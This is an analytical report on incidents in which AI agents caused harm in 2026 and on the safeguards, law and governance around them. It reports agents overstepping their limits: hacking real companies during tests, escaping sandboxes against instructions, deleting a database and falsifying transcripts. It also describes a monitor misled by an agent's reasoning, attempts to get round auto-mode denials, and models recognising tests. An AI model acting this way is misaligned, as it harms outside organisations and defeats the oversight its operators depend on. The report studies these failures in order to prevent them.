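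The classifiers did best, but the test was easy because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The classifiers reacted to those instructions almost immediately, so they would have stopped the whole exercise rather than the moment when it went wrong. When Anthropic ran them on the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each case, so they would probably catch an office agent that started hacking. They are much less relevant to an agent that does damage with permissions it already has. Deleting a database isn't hacking, for example, and Cursor was already a released product when it deleted PocketOS's database.

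Auto mode is closer to what an office agent needs, because it checks for harmful actions of any kind. It denied few of the research model's actions, possibly because its instructions were to allow hacking exercises. Mythos 5 often tried to get round auto mode's denials, though only in fairly simple ways, and Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped it.

The monitor's failure is more troubling. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, also an AI model, treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. When Anthropic hid the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An agent's mistaken reasoning may therefore mislead its monitor too.

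So Anthropic's July statement is true of its hacking classifiers but too broad for its safeguards as a whole. There are also reasons to doubt that good safeguards on released products are enough to prevent agents from overstepping.

A low rate can still produce many cases when enough people use a product. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses. That could still mean dozens of cases per million responses, though most would presumably be trivial.

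Many agents also run outside the conditions that these tests assume. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and other work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, points out that Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover all such internal use and could easily be disabled. In one case, an agent deleted computing jobs while working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging. Anthropic says some outside partners also have access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, and in August it was still developing rules for these partners.

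The developers tested their own safeguards, on incidents they had already studied. They have an interest in reassuring customers, though Anthropic did publish the results that embarrassed it. Independent checks would help a lot. According to the commentary on the risk report, a METR employee spent three weeks earlier in the year attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since gained the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees.

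Safeguards on released products probably make break-ins much rarer. The 100-fold figure is too uncertain to show how much rarer, and it concerns hacking exercises rather than the work most agents do.

### Giving an agent freedom in stages

Operators can give an agent more autonomy in stages, an approach called staged autonomy. At first the agent only suggests actions, and a person carries them out. If its suggestions are good, it may carry out actions itself after a person approves each one. Later it may act without approval within fixed limits. A purchasing agent, for example, might first draft orders, then place them when a manager agrees, and eventually place any order under $500 with a supplier on an approved list without asking. The operator can move the agent back a stage if something goes wrong.

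The middle stage depends on whether human approval works, and the evidence from these incidents is mixed. In the clearest success, the volunteer in the UK test refused an agent's malicious code. The volunteer was considering a single change to a project they knew well, and had a public warning to rely on.

People did worse when they had to judge a stream of alerts. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June. At Anthropic, automated checks flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These people were specialists at leading AI companies, so a busy office manager would probably not do better. But they were reviewing warnings rather than approving an agent's actions one by one, so this is only indirect evidence of how well people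 approve actions.

A person asked to approve every action could still miss the harmful one. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely had more than 2,000 actions, and the model first found the real company at around action 1,816. By then, the person would have approved about 1,800 legitimate attacks on a practice target, and the next request would have looked much like the others.

The person approving an action also has to see what it does, not just how the agent describes it. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent proposed a malicious change to the company's code and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". An approver who read only that description could easily have mistaken the change for routine maintenance.

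It makes more sense to have software pick out the few actions that need a human decision. Anthropic's auto mode does a version of this by denying actions that look dangerous and asking the user only after three denials in a row. This interrupts the user less, but the user never hears about actions the software fails to recognise as dangerous, and it would have missed most of the research model's actions.

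Limits at the last stage work best when the agent can't change them. For example, a payment card with a $500 limit is safer than an instruction not to spend more than $500, because it doesn't rely on the agent to obey. Even enforced limits can fail against a very capable agent, as OpenAI's network controls did, but an agent has much less reason to attack such limits in most office tasks than in an impossible hacking test.

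When an agent works across organisations, the best time to require human approval is probably just before an action that the operator can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of its customers' agents, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. A person could review that few requests properly, provided that the software reliably identified them.

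## Why do existing oversight and rules fail to stop agents in time?

Endeavor Intelligence's second condition is legacy governance, meaning approval, access, audit and incident rules that predate agents. They suit agents poorly, especially when two organisations' agents deal with each other. In most of the known break-ins, though, ordinary security measures would have worked if someone had applied them properly.

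Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report gives the fullest account of the problem. It lists possible controls for each kind of failure and who could apply them, but doesn't commit the Australian government to any policy. One of its examples, a coffee order, is useful for testing each kind of rule.

### An order for coffee

A company's purchasing agent orders coffee from a supplier, and the supplier's agent acts on the order. The order gives the item as coffee, the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. On the buyer's side this means 18 bags on 7 March, but on the supplier's side it means 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents have handled a valid order in the normal way.

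Deals like this are still rare. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but Reid and colleagues note that people still negotiate for the suppliers. A sales clerk might well question an order that looked odd.

Most companies approve software before it goes live. This works if the people approving it can list what it will do and it keeps doing the same things afterwards. An article in Solicitors Journal, a legal magazine, points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on the documents it reads, its memory and the replies it gets. The coffee buyer may have tested its agent thoroughly with a supplier that had people on its sales desk. If the supplier then replaces them with an agent, the buyer's test results no longer describe the situation, even though the buyer has changed nothing.

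Approval rules can also be too strict. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Other companies narrow the agent's task until it fits a traditional risk assessment. Companies lose some of the benefit of agents this way, but the strictness presumably prevents accidents too, so legacy governance doesn't always make a failure more likely.

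Access rules give each job the permissions it needs and split sensitive work between people, so that one person requests a payment and another approves it. But an agent that inherits a manager's account may be able to request, approve and make the same payment. Solicitors Journal warns that a quarterly review can confirm that someone authorised each permission and still miss what the agent can do with all of them together.

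Permissions can also change while an agent is working. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that lets its agent spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit, but the agent, which checked it only at the start, agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking the limit again just before the agent commits would prevent this.

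Agents can get round access rules by asking other agents to act for them. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to pay suppliers might ask one that is to make a payment, and the second agent may do so because it treats the request as a proper instruction. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. It is older than AI, but Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

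A periodic audit works if problems develop slowly enough for an auditor to catch them and if the records explain what happened. The coffee buyer's auditor would find a complete and valid order. The agent could add a written explanation of what it did, but that wouldn't be independent evidence. The agent might also place thousands of orders between two audits, and the same confusion over dates could affect many of them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler makes the related point that logs nobody checks only help a company reconstruct what has already happened.

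Incident response usually means stopping the faulty system, restoring the earlier state and finding the cause. In the coffee example, nobody may notice the mistake until 7 March, when the bags don't arrive. By then the supplier may have set aside stock or hired a haulier, and the buyer can't cancel those commitments alone. Stopping an agent also may not stop other agents it has started to help with its work. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown on to all of those agents, and giving each one a time limit in case the shutdown doesn't reach it.

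The two companies could have prevented the coffee mistake by agreeing in advance on units and date formats. They could also have had both agents restate the terms before committing, or allowed a cooling-off period in which a person could cancel. None of these measures needs new technology, though a cooling-off period loses some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

### What a second organisation adds

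If one company ran both agents, it could read both logs, correct the date format and stop both agents. When a different company runs each agent, nobody can do all of this alone.

The buyer's log shows what its agent sent, and the supplier's log shows what its agent did next. An investigator needs both to find the mistake. Reid and colleagues propose a shared way of identifying agents and a common log that no company can secretly alter. Each company would sign the record of its own agents' actions, which would commit the company to that record but wouldn't prove it was true.

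Companies have to agree on such a log before anything goes wrong, and the victim of a break-in usually has no agreement with the agent's operator. Hugging Face had detailed evidence of the July intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models had done it.

Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that causes an incident may hold the main evidence but have no reason to look at it until something else prompts a search. This fits the Anthropic cases, in which at least some of the victims had noticed nothing. The firm overstates the problem when it says that the affected companies in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases failed to identify the activity themselves, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the OpenAI case.

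Contracts can settle part of this in advance. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with model providers, testing companies and sandbox suppliers require the supplier to tell them about any incident that starts in its systems and reaches theirs. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry during a test, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. Their owners had no part in the test and no obvious reason to have a contract covering it.

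It is also hard to stop a problem that spreads through a service many companies share, such as a marketplace or a registry of tools. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Reid and colleagues think something similar could work for agents, but no standards body has brought the operators together to build it. The legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt that interrupted other companies' business is also unclear.

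A shared service can sometimes act alone. PyPI, the registry in the Mythos 5 case, removed the malicious package automatically, which limited the damage.

### Who is answerable?

Responsibility may fall on the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs the agent, a vendor that supplied or hosted part of the system, or the affected organisation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, which makes responsibility fairly simple to assign.

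Ordinary use often involves several companies. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent came from Cursor, the model from Anthropic and the storage from a cloud provider. Any of these companies, or PocketOS itself, might have prevented the loss. For example, PocketOS could have restricted the agent's access, and the cloud provider could have asked for confirmation before deleting the backups.

The operator is usually the first candidate for liability, because it chose the agent's task and permissions. Solicitors Journal argues that whoever delegates authority takes on the legal exposure, so a company that gives an agent the means to spend its money can't excuse itself by saying nobody intended the purchase. The article cites no statute or case, but existing US contract law partly supports it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two automated systems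 can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The coffee buyer therefore couldn't escape the order just because an agent placed it, though it could still argue that the two sides never agreed on the same thing.

Outsiders with no contract have a harder time recovering their losses. No US federal statute sets out who pays when an AI agent harms a third party, so victims there must rely on older law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, allows some victims to sue, but it generally requires intentional access without permission. OpenAI didn't intend its agents to enter Hugging Face, which would make such a claim difficult. A negligence claim fits better because the victim would have to show carelessness rather than intent. But American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may include the cost of cleaning up after a break-in.

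Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation, so it could help a person injured by a defective agent but not a company in Hugging Face's position. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

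### What companies must report

Two laws require some AI developers to report serious incidents. US federal law has no general equivalent, though some older rules on cyberattacks may apply.

| Law | In force | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
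| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| US securities rules | Since December 2023 | Listed companies disclose cyberattacks on them that would matter to investors | Four business days after deciding that the attack is material |

It is doubtful whether either AI law covers the Hugging Face intrusion. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

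- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

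Only the last could plausibly apply. The agents falsified some transcripts and took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and their test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could argue that none of this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The EU's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights. The known harm at Hugging Face doesn't clearly meet that definition either. The duty also concerns models on the EU market, so it applies more clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the unreleased model that led the attack. The AI Act has a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has moved to postpone it from August 2026 to December 2027.

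Both laws are therefore better suited to disasters than to near misses, and a case can easily meet the lower threshold without triggering either law. Neither law requires the developer to tell the victim. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

Privacy law puts the burden of reporting on the victim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator. It could have to report an intrusion it barely understands, while the agent's operator has no matching duty to share the logs that explain what happened.

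Even California's limited duty may not last. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI policy. The framework was still a proposal in July 2026.

### How officials responded to the summer's incidents

American officials first tried to find out what had happened. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The records matter because OpenAI's logs hold most of the evidence of how its agents came to attack. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation.

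METR called on companies to log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. It wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, these researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. To investigate further, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.

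METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI allowed an investigation of this narrower kind, which left out its own safeguards and decisions. METR can ask for more but cannot compel a company to cooperate.

The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It includes protections against unintended access to systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The vice president said that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’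 executive order and industry accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

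The controls are directly relevant to the summer's incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor with good access might well have found the open internet connections or questioned the decision to let OpenAI's test continue after an alert.

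The commitments have other weaknesses. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, had raised the question of enforcement before the White House released the accord. The new deadlines bind only six companies, not the many others that run agents, and none covers reporting an intrusion to an outsider.

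### Would the old tools have worked?

Existing oversight has worked better than its critics suggest. Security monitoring exposed the attack on Hugging Face and the agents' misbehaviour in the UK test. Ordinary code review also stopped a malicious change in that test. Blocking internet access would have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

Least privilege, the practice of giving each user only the access a job requires, would also have helped. The agent at PocketOS could not have deleted the backups with a key that lacked permission to do so, however badly it misjudged its task.

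IST finds three conditions common to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AI Security Institute incidents: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Two of these are familiar problems in network security. The finding about monitoring slightly oversimplifies the OpenAI incident. Staff there received an alert but let the test run, so detecting the problem did not stop the agents.

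*Delegation Without Living Governance* rejects rules written in advance partly because of the law of requisite variety, which it takes to mean that a regulator needs at least as much complexity and speed as the system it regulates. But a regulator can also limit what the system can do. A closed network connection, for example, is simple and never changes, yet it blocks an agent's next step without anyone having to predict it.

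Reid and colleagues think that least privilege, separation of duties, audit trails and supplier checks all carry over from managing people, so companies should extend these practices to agents instead of starting again. But they also identify new problems, such as that one flaw can affect thousands of copies of an agent at once, and that the threat of dismissal doesn't deter agents.

But the old tools have limits. OpenAI's agents got past its network restrictions through a flaw in the software that enforced them. Detection can also come too late. In the UK test, agents had been overstepping for days before anyone noticed. IST adds that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. Many other organisations would probably have taken longer to notice.

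For the known break-ins, the fault therefore lies more in how companies applied their rules than in the rules themselves. Still, some rules are almost impossible to apply well. If a company requires staff to review every action and its agents take more actions than anyone can read, better staff won't solve the problem. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when the queue gets too long.

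They also recommend slipping known mistakes into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. A company can use the results to tell the two kinds of fault apart. If reviewers catch the mistakes when they have plenty of time but miss them under a normal workload, the rule requires more checking than they have time for. If they miss the mistakes even with enough time, they probably need better training or information.

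The coffee order is different because it would go wrong even if both companies followed all their own rules. Neither company's rules cover what the other's data means, and closing a network connection or restricting a key wouldn't correct a date. Legacy governance is weakest in dealings like this, which are still uncommon. This weakness explains little of the harm so far, but it will matter more if suppliers adopt agents as readily as buyers have.

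## Do fast model updates make a failure more likely?

Endeavor Intelligence's third condition is that developers update models faster than anyone can review the effects. They often do, which makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. This probably raises the risk for operators that don't notice an update or can't test it in time. But there is little evidence that updates make a major failure more likely overall, and a new version often behaves better than the one it replaces.

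### How an update changes an agent

When a developer replaces or retrains the model beneath an agent, the agent may behave differently even if the operator's code, instructions and permissions stay the same. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to deal with late deliveries. The old model always emails the supplier, but the new one, trained to be more persistent, cancels the order and buys the goods elsewhere. The agent had permission to cancel orders all along, but the company didn't know how much it was relying on the old model's caution.

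Even a trivial change in a model's output can break an agent. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person copying the code would leave out the marks, but software that automatically ran the whole answer would fail.

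Engineers at Google described this problem long before there were AI agents. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues called it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing about models that combine many inputs into a prediction, such as whether someone will click on an advertisement. If engineers change one input and retrain the model, the importance of every other input may change too, so they can't improve one part in isolation. They also warned that if other systems use a model's output without the model owner's knowledge, the owner can't tell the people who run those systems about a change.

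Endeavor Intelligence applies the rule to agents and adds that dependencies between agents stay invisible until one of them breaks. The extension is reasonable, but the rule means only that any behaviour might change, not that most behaviour does.

### Is there a significant update every two to three weeks?

Endeavor Intelligence claims that major laboratories ship significant updates every two to three weeks, but gives no source. That would be 17 to 26 updates a year for a single developer.

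Anthropic's record suggests a slower pace. Its new models in 2026, as of autumn, included Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is eight in nine or ten months, or about one every five weeks. The count may leave out some smaller releases, and it treats models released as a pair, such as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as one. Three developers working at this pace would together average more than one update every two weeks, so the claim is plausible for the industry as a whole.

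However, an agent usually runs on one model at a time, so its operator doesn't have to deal with every release in the industry. Even an operator that always moves to the newest model of one type has more than three weeks between updates. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and Mythos 5 followed nine weeks later.

The essay's example of a forced change is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5.1, the day before the essay appeared in March. OpenAI had released that model only in November 2025, so some users had about four months with it. A developer can remove a model from its chat product and still sell access to it through an API. Endeavor Intelligence doesn't distinguish between chat and API access, so it goes too far when it says that every workflow built on GPT-5.1 changed.

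Counting models also misses some changes, because developers can alter the safeguards around a model without renaming it. Anthropic's June correction to its published assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 refers to a "prior version of these safeguards". Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of the same model. An operator could therefore see its agent's behaviour change even though the underlying model was the same.

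Whether five weeks is enough time depends on how long an operator takes to retest its agent. Good figures on this are scarce, but it's possible to work out roughly how many test runs an operator needs. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that its agent does something harmful in fewer than one run in 1,000. It then needs about 3,000 runs without a single harmful one, because an agent with exactly that failure rate would get through 3,000 runs cleanly only about 5% of the time:

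0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A purchasing agent that places 100 orders a day would take a month to place about 3,000. The operator could run simulated orders much faster, but the simulated suppliers might not behave like real ones.

Comparing two versions is harder still. If an update doubled the rate of harmful runs from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the operator would need about 23,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. Few companies are likely to run that many tests for every update. A quick retest can show that a new model still fills in forms correctly, but it reveals little about rare, serious failures.

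### Updates can raise or lower the risk

According to IST, OpenAI said that earlier models had given up at the same sandbox obstacle that the newer agents in the Hugging Face attack got past. This is the clearest sign that an update can raise the risk. A test showing that the old models couldn't escape would have been little help in predicting whether the new ones could. The comparison isn't controlled, though, as the newer agents may have had more time or different instructions.

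IST also describes an internal OpenAI model built for long tasks. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Instead, it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so it could propose a change to a public project on GitHub. An older model with less skill or persistence might have tried to break the same instruction, but it would probably have failed.

Anthropic's three July disclosures are weak evidence that newer models are safer, which would count against the idea that fast updates make a failure more likely. Of the three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised that its target was real. But the models had different targets and saw different evidence that those targets were real, and Mythos 5 and the newest model each had only one affected run. If all three models had been equally likely to be the one that stopped, there would still have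 been a one-in-three chance that it was the newest.

The newest model didn't behave especially well either. btw.media points out that it stopped only after compromising an application, and it usually carried on in the replays. The fourth incident Anthropic found makes the pattern even less clear, because it involved the oldest of the four models, which had repeatedly tried to give up.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise allows a fairer comparison, because each model faced roughly the same situation. In that exercise, replacing Sonnet 5 with the more capable Mythos 5 would have made severe harm almost seven times as likely, while switching from Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5 could have reduced the risk.

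A version can also be better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in about 2,300 sessions covering 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's published assessment. The model did better than its predecessors on almost every measure of safety, often by a lot. Yet Anthropic considered it the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives three reasons:

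- The model's skill at hacking meant that it could do more harm when it did misbehave.
- It chose complex methods that people found harder to follow.
- Users had good reason to give it more freedom and check its work less.

The last reason matters most for ordinary use. If a new version oversteps half as often per task but its users give it five times as many unsupervised tasks, the number of incidents rises to two and a half times what it was. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether this is happening.

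Mythos Preview also showed signs of recognising that it was in a test about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. If the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, its good results are harder to trust. *Section 4a* attributes the increase more to how the model worded its refusals than to any change in its reasoning, so the increase may be less worrying than it sounds.

Hacking ability has kept improving since then. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 on its internal hacking tests, and that Mythos 5.1 clearly outperforms Opus 5 on most of them, including ExploitGym. How an update affects the risk therefore depends on whether the model's restraint and the safeguards around it improve quickly enough to offset its greater ability.

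### Can operators just keep the old version?

The best objection to the third condition is that operators don't have to accept updates as they arrive. Developers that sell access to models through an API typically let customers request an exact version, which is called version pinning. Operators can test the next version on past tasks, then give it a small share of real work and compare the results. If something goes wrong, they can go back to the old version. Companies have managed other software this way for decades.

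This works well for a careful operator that controls its own agent, but unless the operator has its own copy of the model, pinning lasts only until the developer retires that version. A company that hasn't finished testing the replacement by the retirement date must either switch anyway or stop using the agent. A company that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes.

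Many companies also don't choose the model their agents use. PocketOS, for example, got its coding agent from Cursor. A vendor like Cursor can switch models to save money or improve the product, and its customers may not know. A contract can require the vendor to give notice, but it doesn't cover agents that belong to other companies. In the earlier coffee order example, the buyer could keep its own model fixed while the coffee supplier switched to one that interpreted dates differently.

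Old versions can be riskier as well. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* notes that the most severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions of the model, so anyone still using one of those would have kept the worse behaviour. Operators who keep an old model also stay exposed if the developer finds that it is easy to hijack and fixes this only in newer models. An operator may therefore have to choose between a version it has tested, which has a known fault, and a safer one it hasn't had time to test.

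Going back to an old version also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done to an outsider. The switch itself can be slow for technical reasons, as Microsoft found in November 2026.

### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed in 74 countries. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces the outage to a July update to the servers that direct traffic to those services. The update passed its tests and ran for more than three months without trouble. But Microsoft had tested it on weaker machines, and its defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores.

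Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, then moved to the affected servers while North American use was at its peak and nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was unavailable. Microsoft first blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue from the day before, but attributed it to planned maintenance in a report of 20 November (Microsoft, 2026). When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed in the same way. The failures peaked within two hours, with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive.

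The usual rollback tools were little help because the defect was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the previous behaviour. Testing and rollback had both been in place, but they did not prevent a major outage.

Other failures followed within days. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide for about five hours (CBS News, 2026, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). This delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, 2026, *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*). Officials said workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable in Arkansas had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system (ABC News, 2026, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*).

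On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using its services, and other large US banks had problems that week. On 17 November, the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, lost the use of its classified internal network. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance".

One theory is that AI models were finding security flaws faster than companies could safely patch them, and that the patches then caused some of the outages. The evidence for this varies a lot from case to case, but it is stronger than the evidence that AI agents were responsible, as some people suspected.

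| Outage | Stated cause | Link to rushed patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Dormant defect from a July update | None known |
| FAA, 13 November | Cable work that overloaded an older system | None known |
| US banks, from 16 November | A "software bug" at Chase, security patching at Bank of America | Fairly well supported, but details are missing |
| NSA, 17 November | Maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language | Plausible, but the origin of the flaw is unknown |

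For the banks, the best evidence is a public statement by Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, who blamed recent glitches on real-time patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched patches to the bank and NSA outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a newspaper story in which three unnamed people said that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing. These accounts may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard the explanation in those briefings.

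Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA maintenance concerned PHP. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source who confirmed this, but it was still unclear whether an AI or a person had found the flaw. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

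The number of patches has grown. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test fixes fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until the fix is installed. He expects fewer patches once companies have fixed the underlying problems.

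It is less clear that outages became more common. In the week to 16 November, the tracking service Downdetector received nearly 6 million reports of problems in the US, the most in a year. But there were only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, when five is typical (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such cascading failures are decades old and have nothing to do with AI-written code.

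None of these outages is a known case of an agent failing. They did far more harm to the public than the Hugging Face intrusion, but they fail the choice test because, as far as anyone has shown, people decided to make the changes. Even where AI found the flaw, an accurate warning followed by a badly tested repair is different from an agent choosing a harmful step. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems that write and change code might have contributed, but no public evidence supports this so far.

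The outages are better evidence about quick changes to old systems than about updates to AI models. Engineers were updating servers, cables and programming software, so the outages support the third condition only indirectly. The Microsoft case is the most useful comparison because the update passed its tests and ran for months before an unusual combination of conditions exposed a fault. A model update could fail in the same way, so an operator that trusted it after a few weeks without problems would be too confident.

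Rapid patching also affects agents whose own models stay the same. An agent that deals with a bank or an airline depends on that company's systems, and the agent's operator can't stop the company from changing them. If a patch changes an error message or makes a payment confirmation arrive late, the agent may respond in a way that nobody has tested.

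## What do earlier failures of automated systems show?

AI agents have worked inside other organisations' systems for only a few years, which is too short a time to show how often serious failures happen. Older automated systems have a longer record. Four of their best-documented failures are the Morris worm of 1988, the Flash Crash of 2010, Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. None of them passes the choice test, because the programs only followed rules that people had written. But in all four, problems spread from one organisation to others, and the worst did far more harm to outsiders than any publicly known failure of an agent.

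### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that network security was weak. He meant the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it.

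Morris's mistake was in how the worm limited its own numbers. When it reached a computer, it checked for an existing copy and normally didn't add another if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would fake a copy to keep the worm out, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would try the same machine, and the extra copies could build up until the machine was unusable. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, mentions a computer at the University of Chicago that logged over 225 attempts in one night. If every attempt had got as far as the check, about 32 extra copies would have been running by morning.

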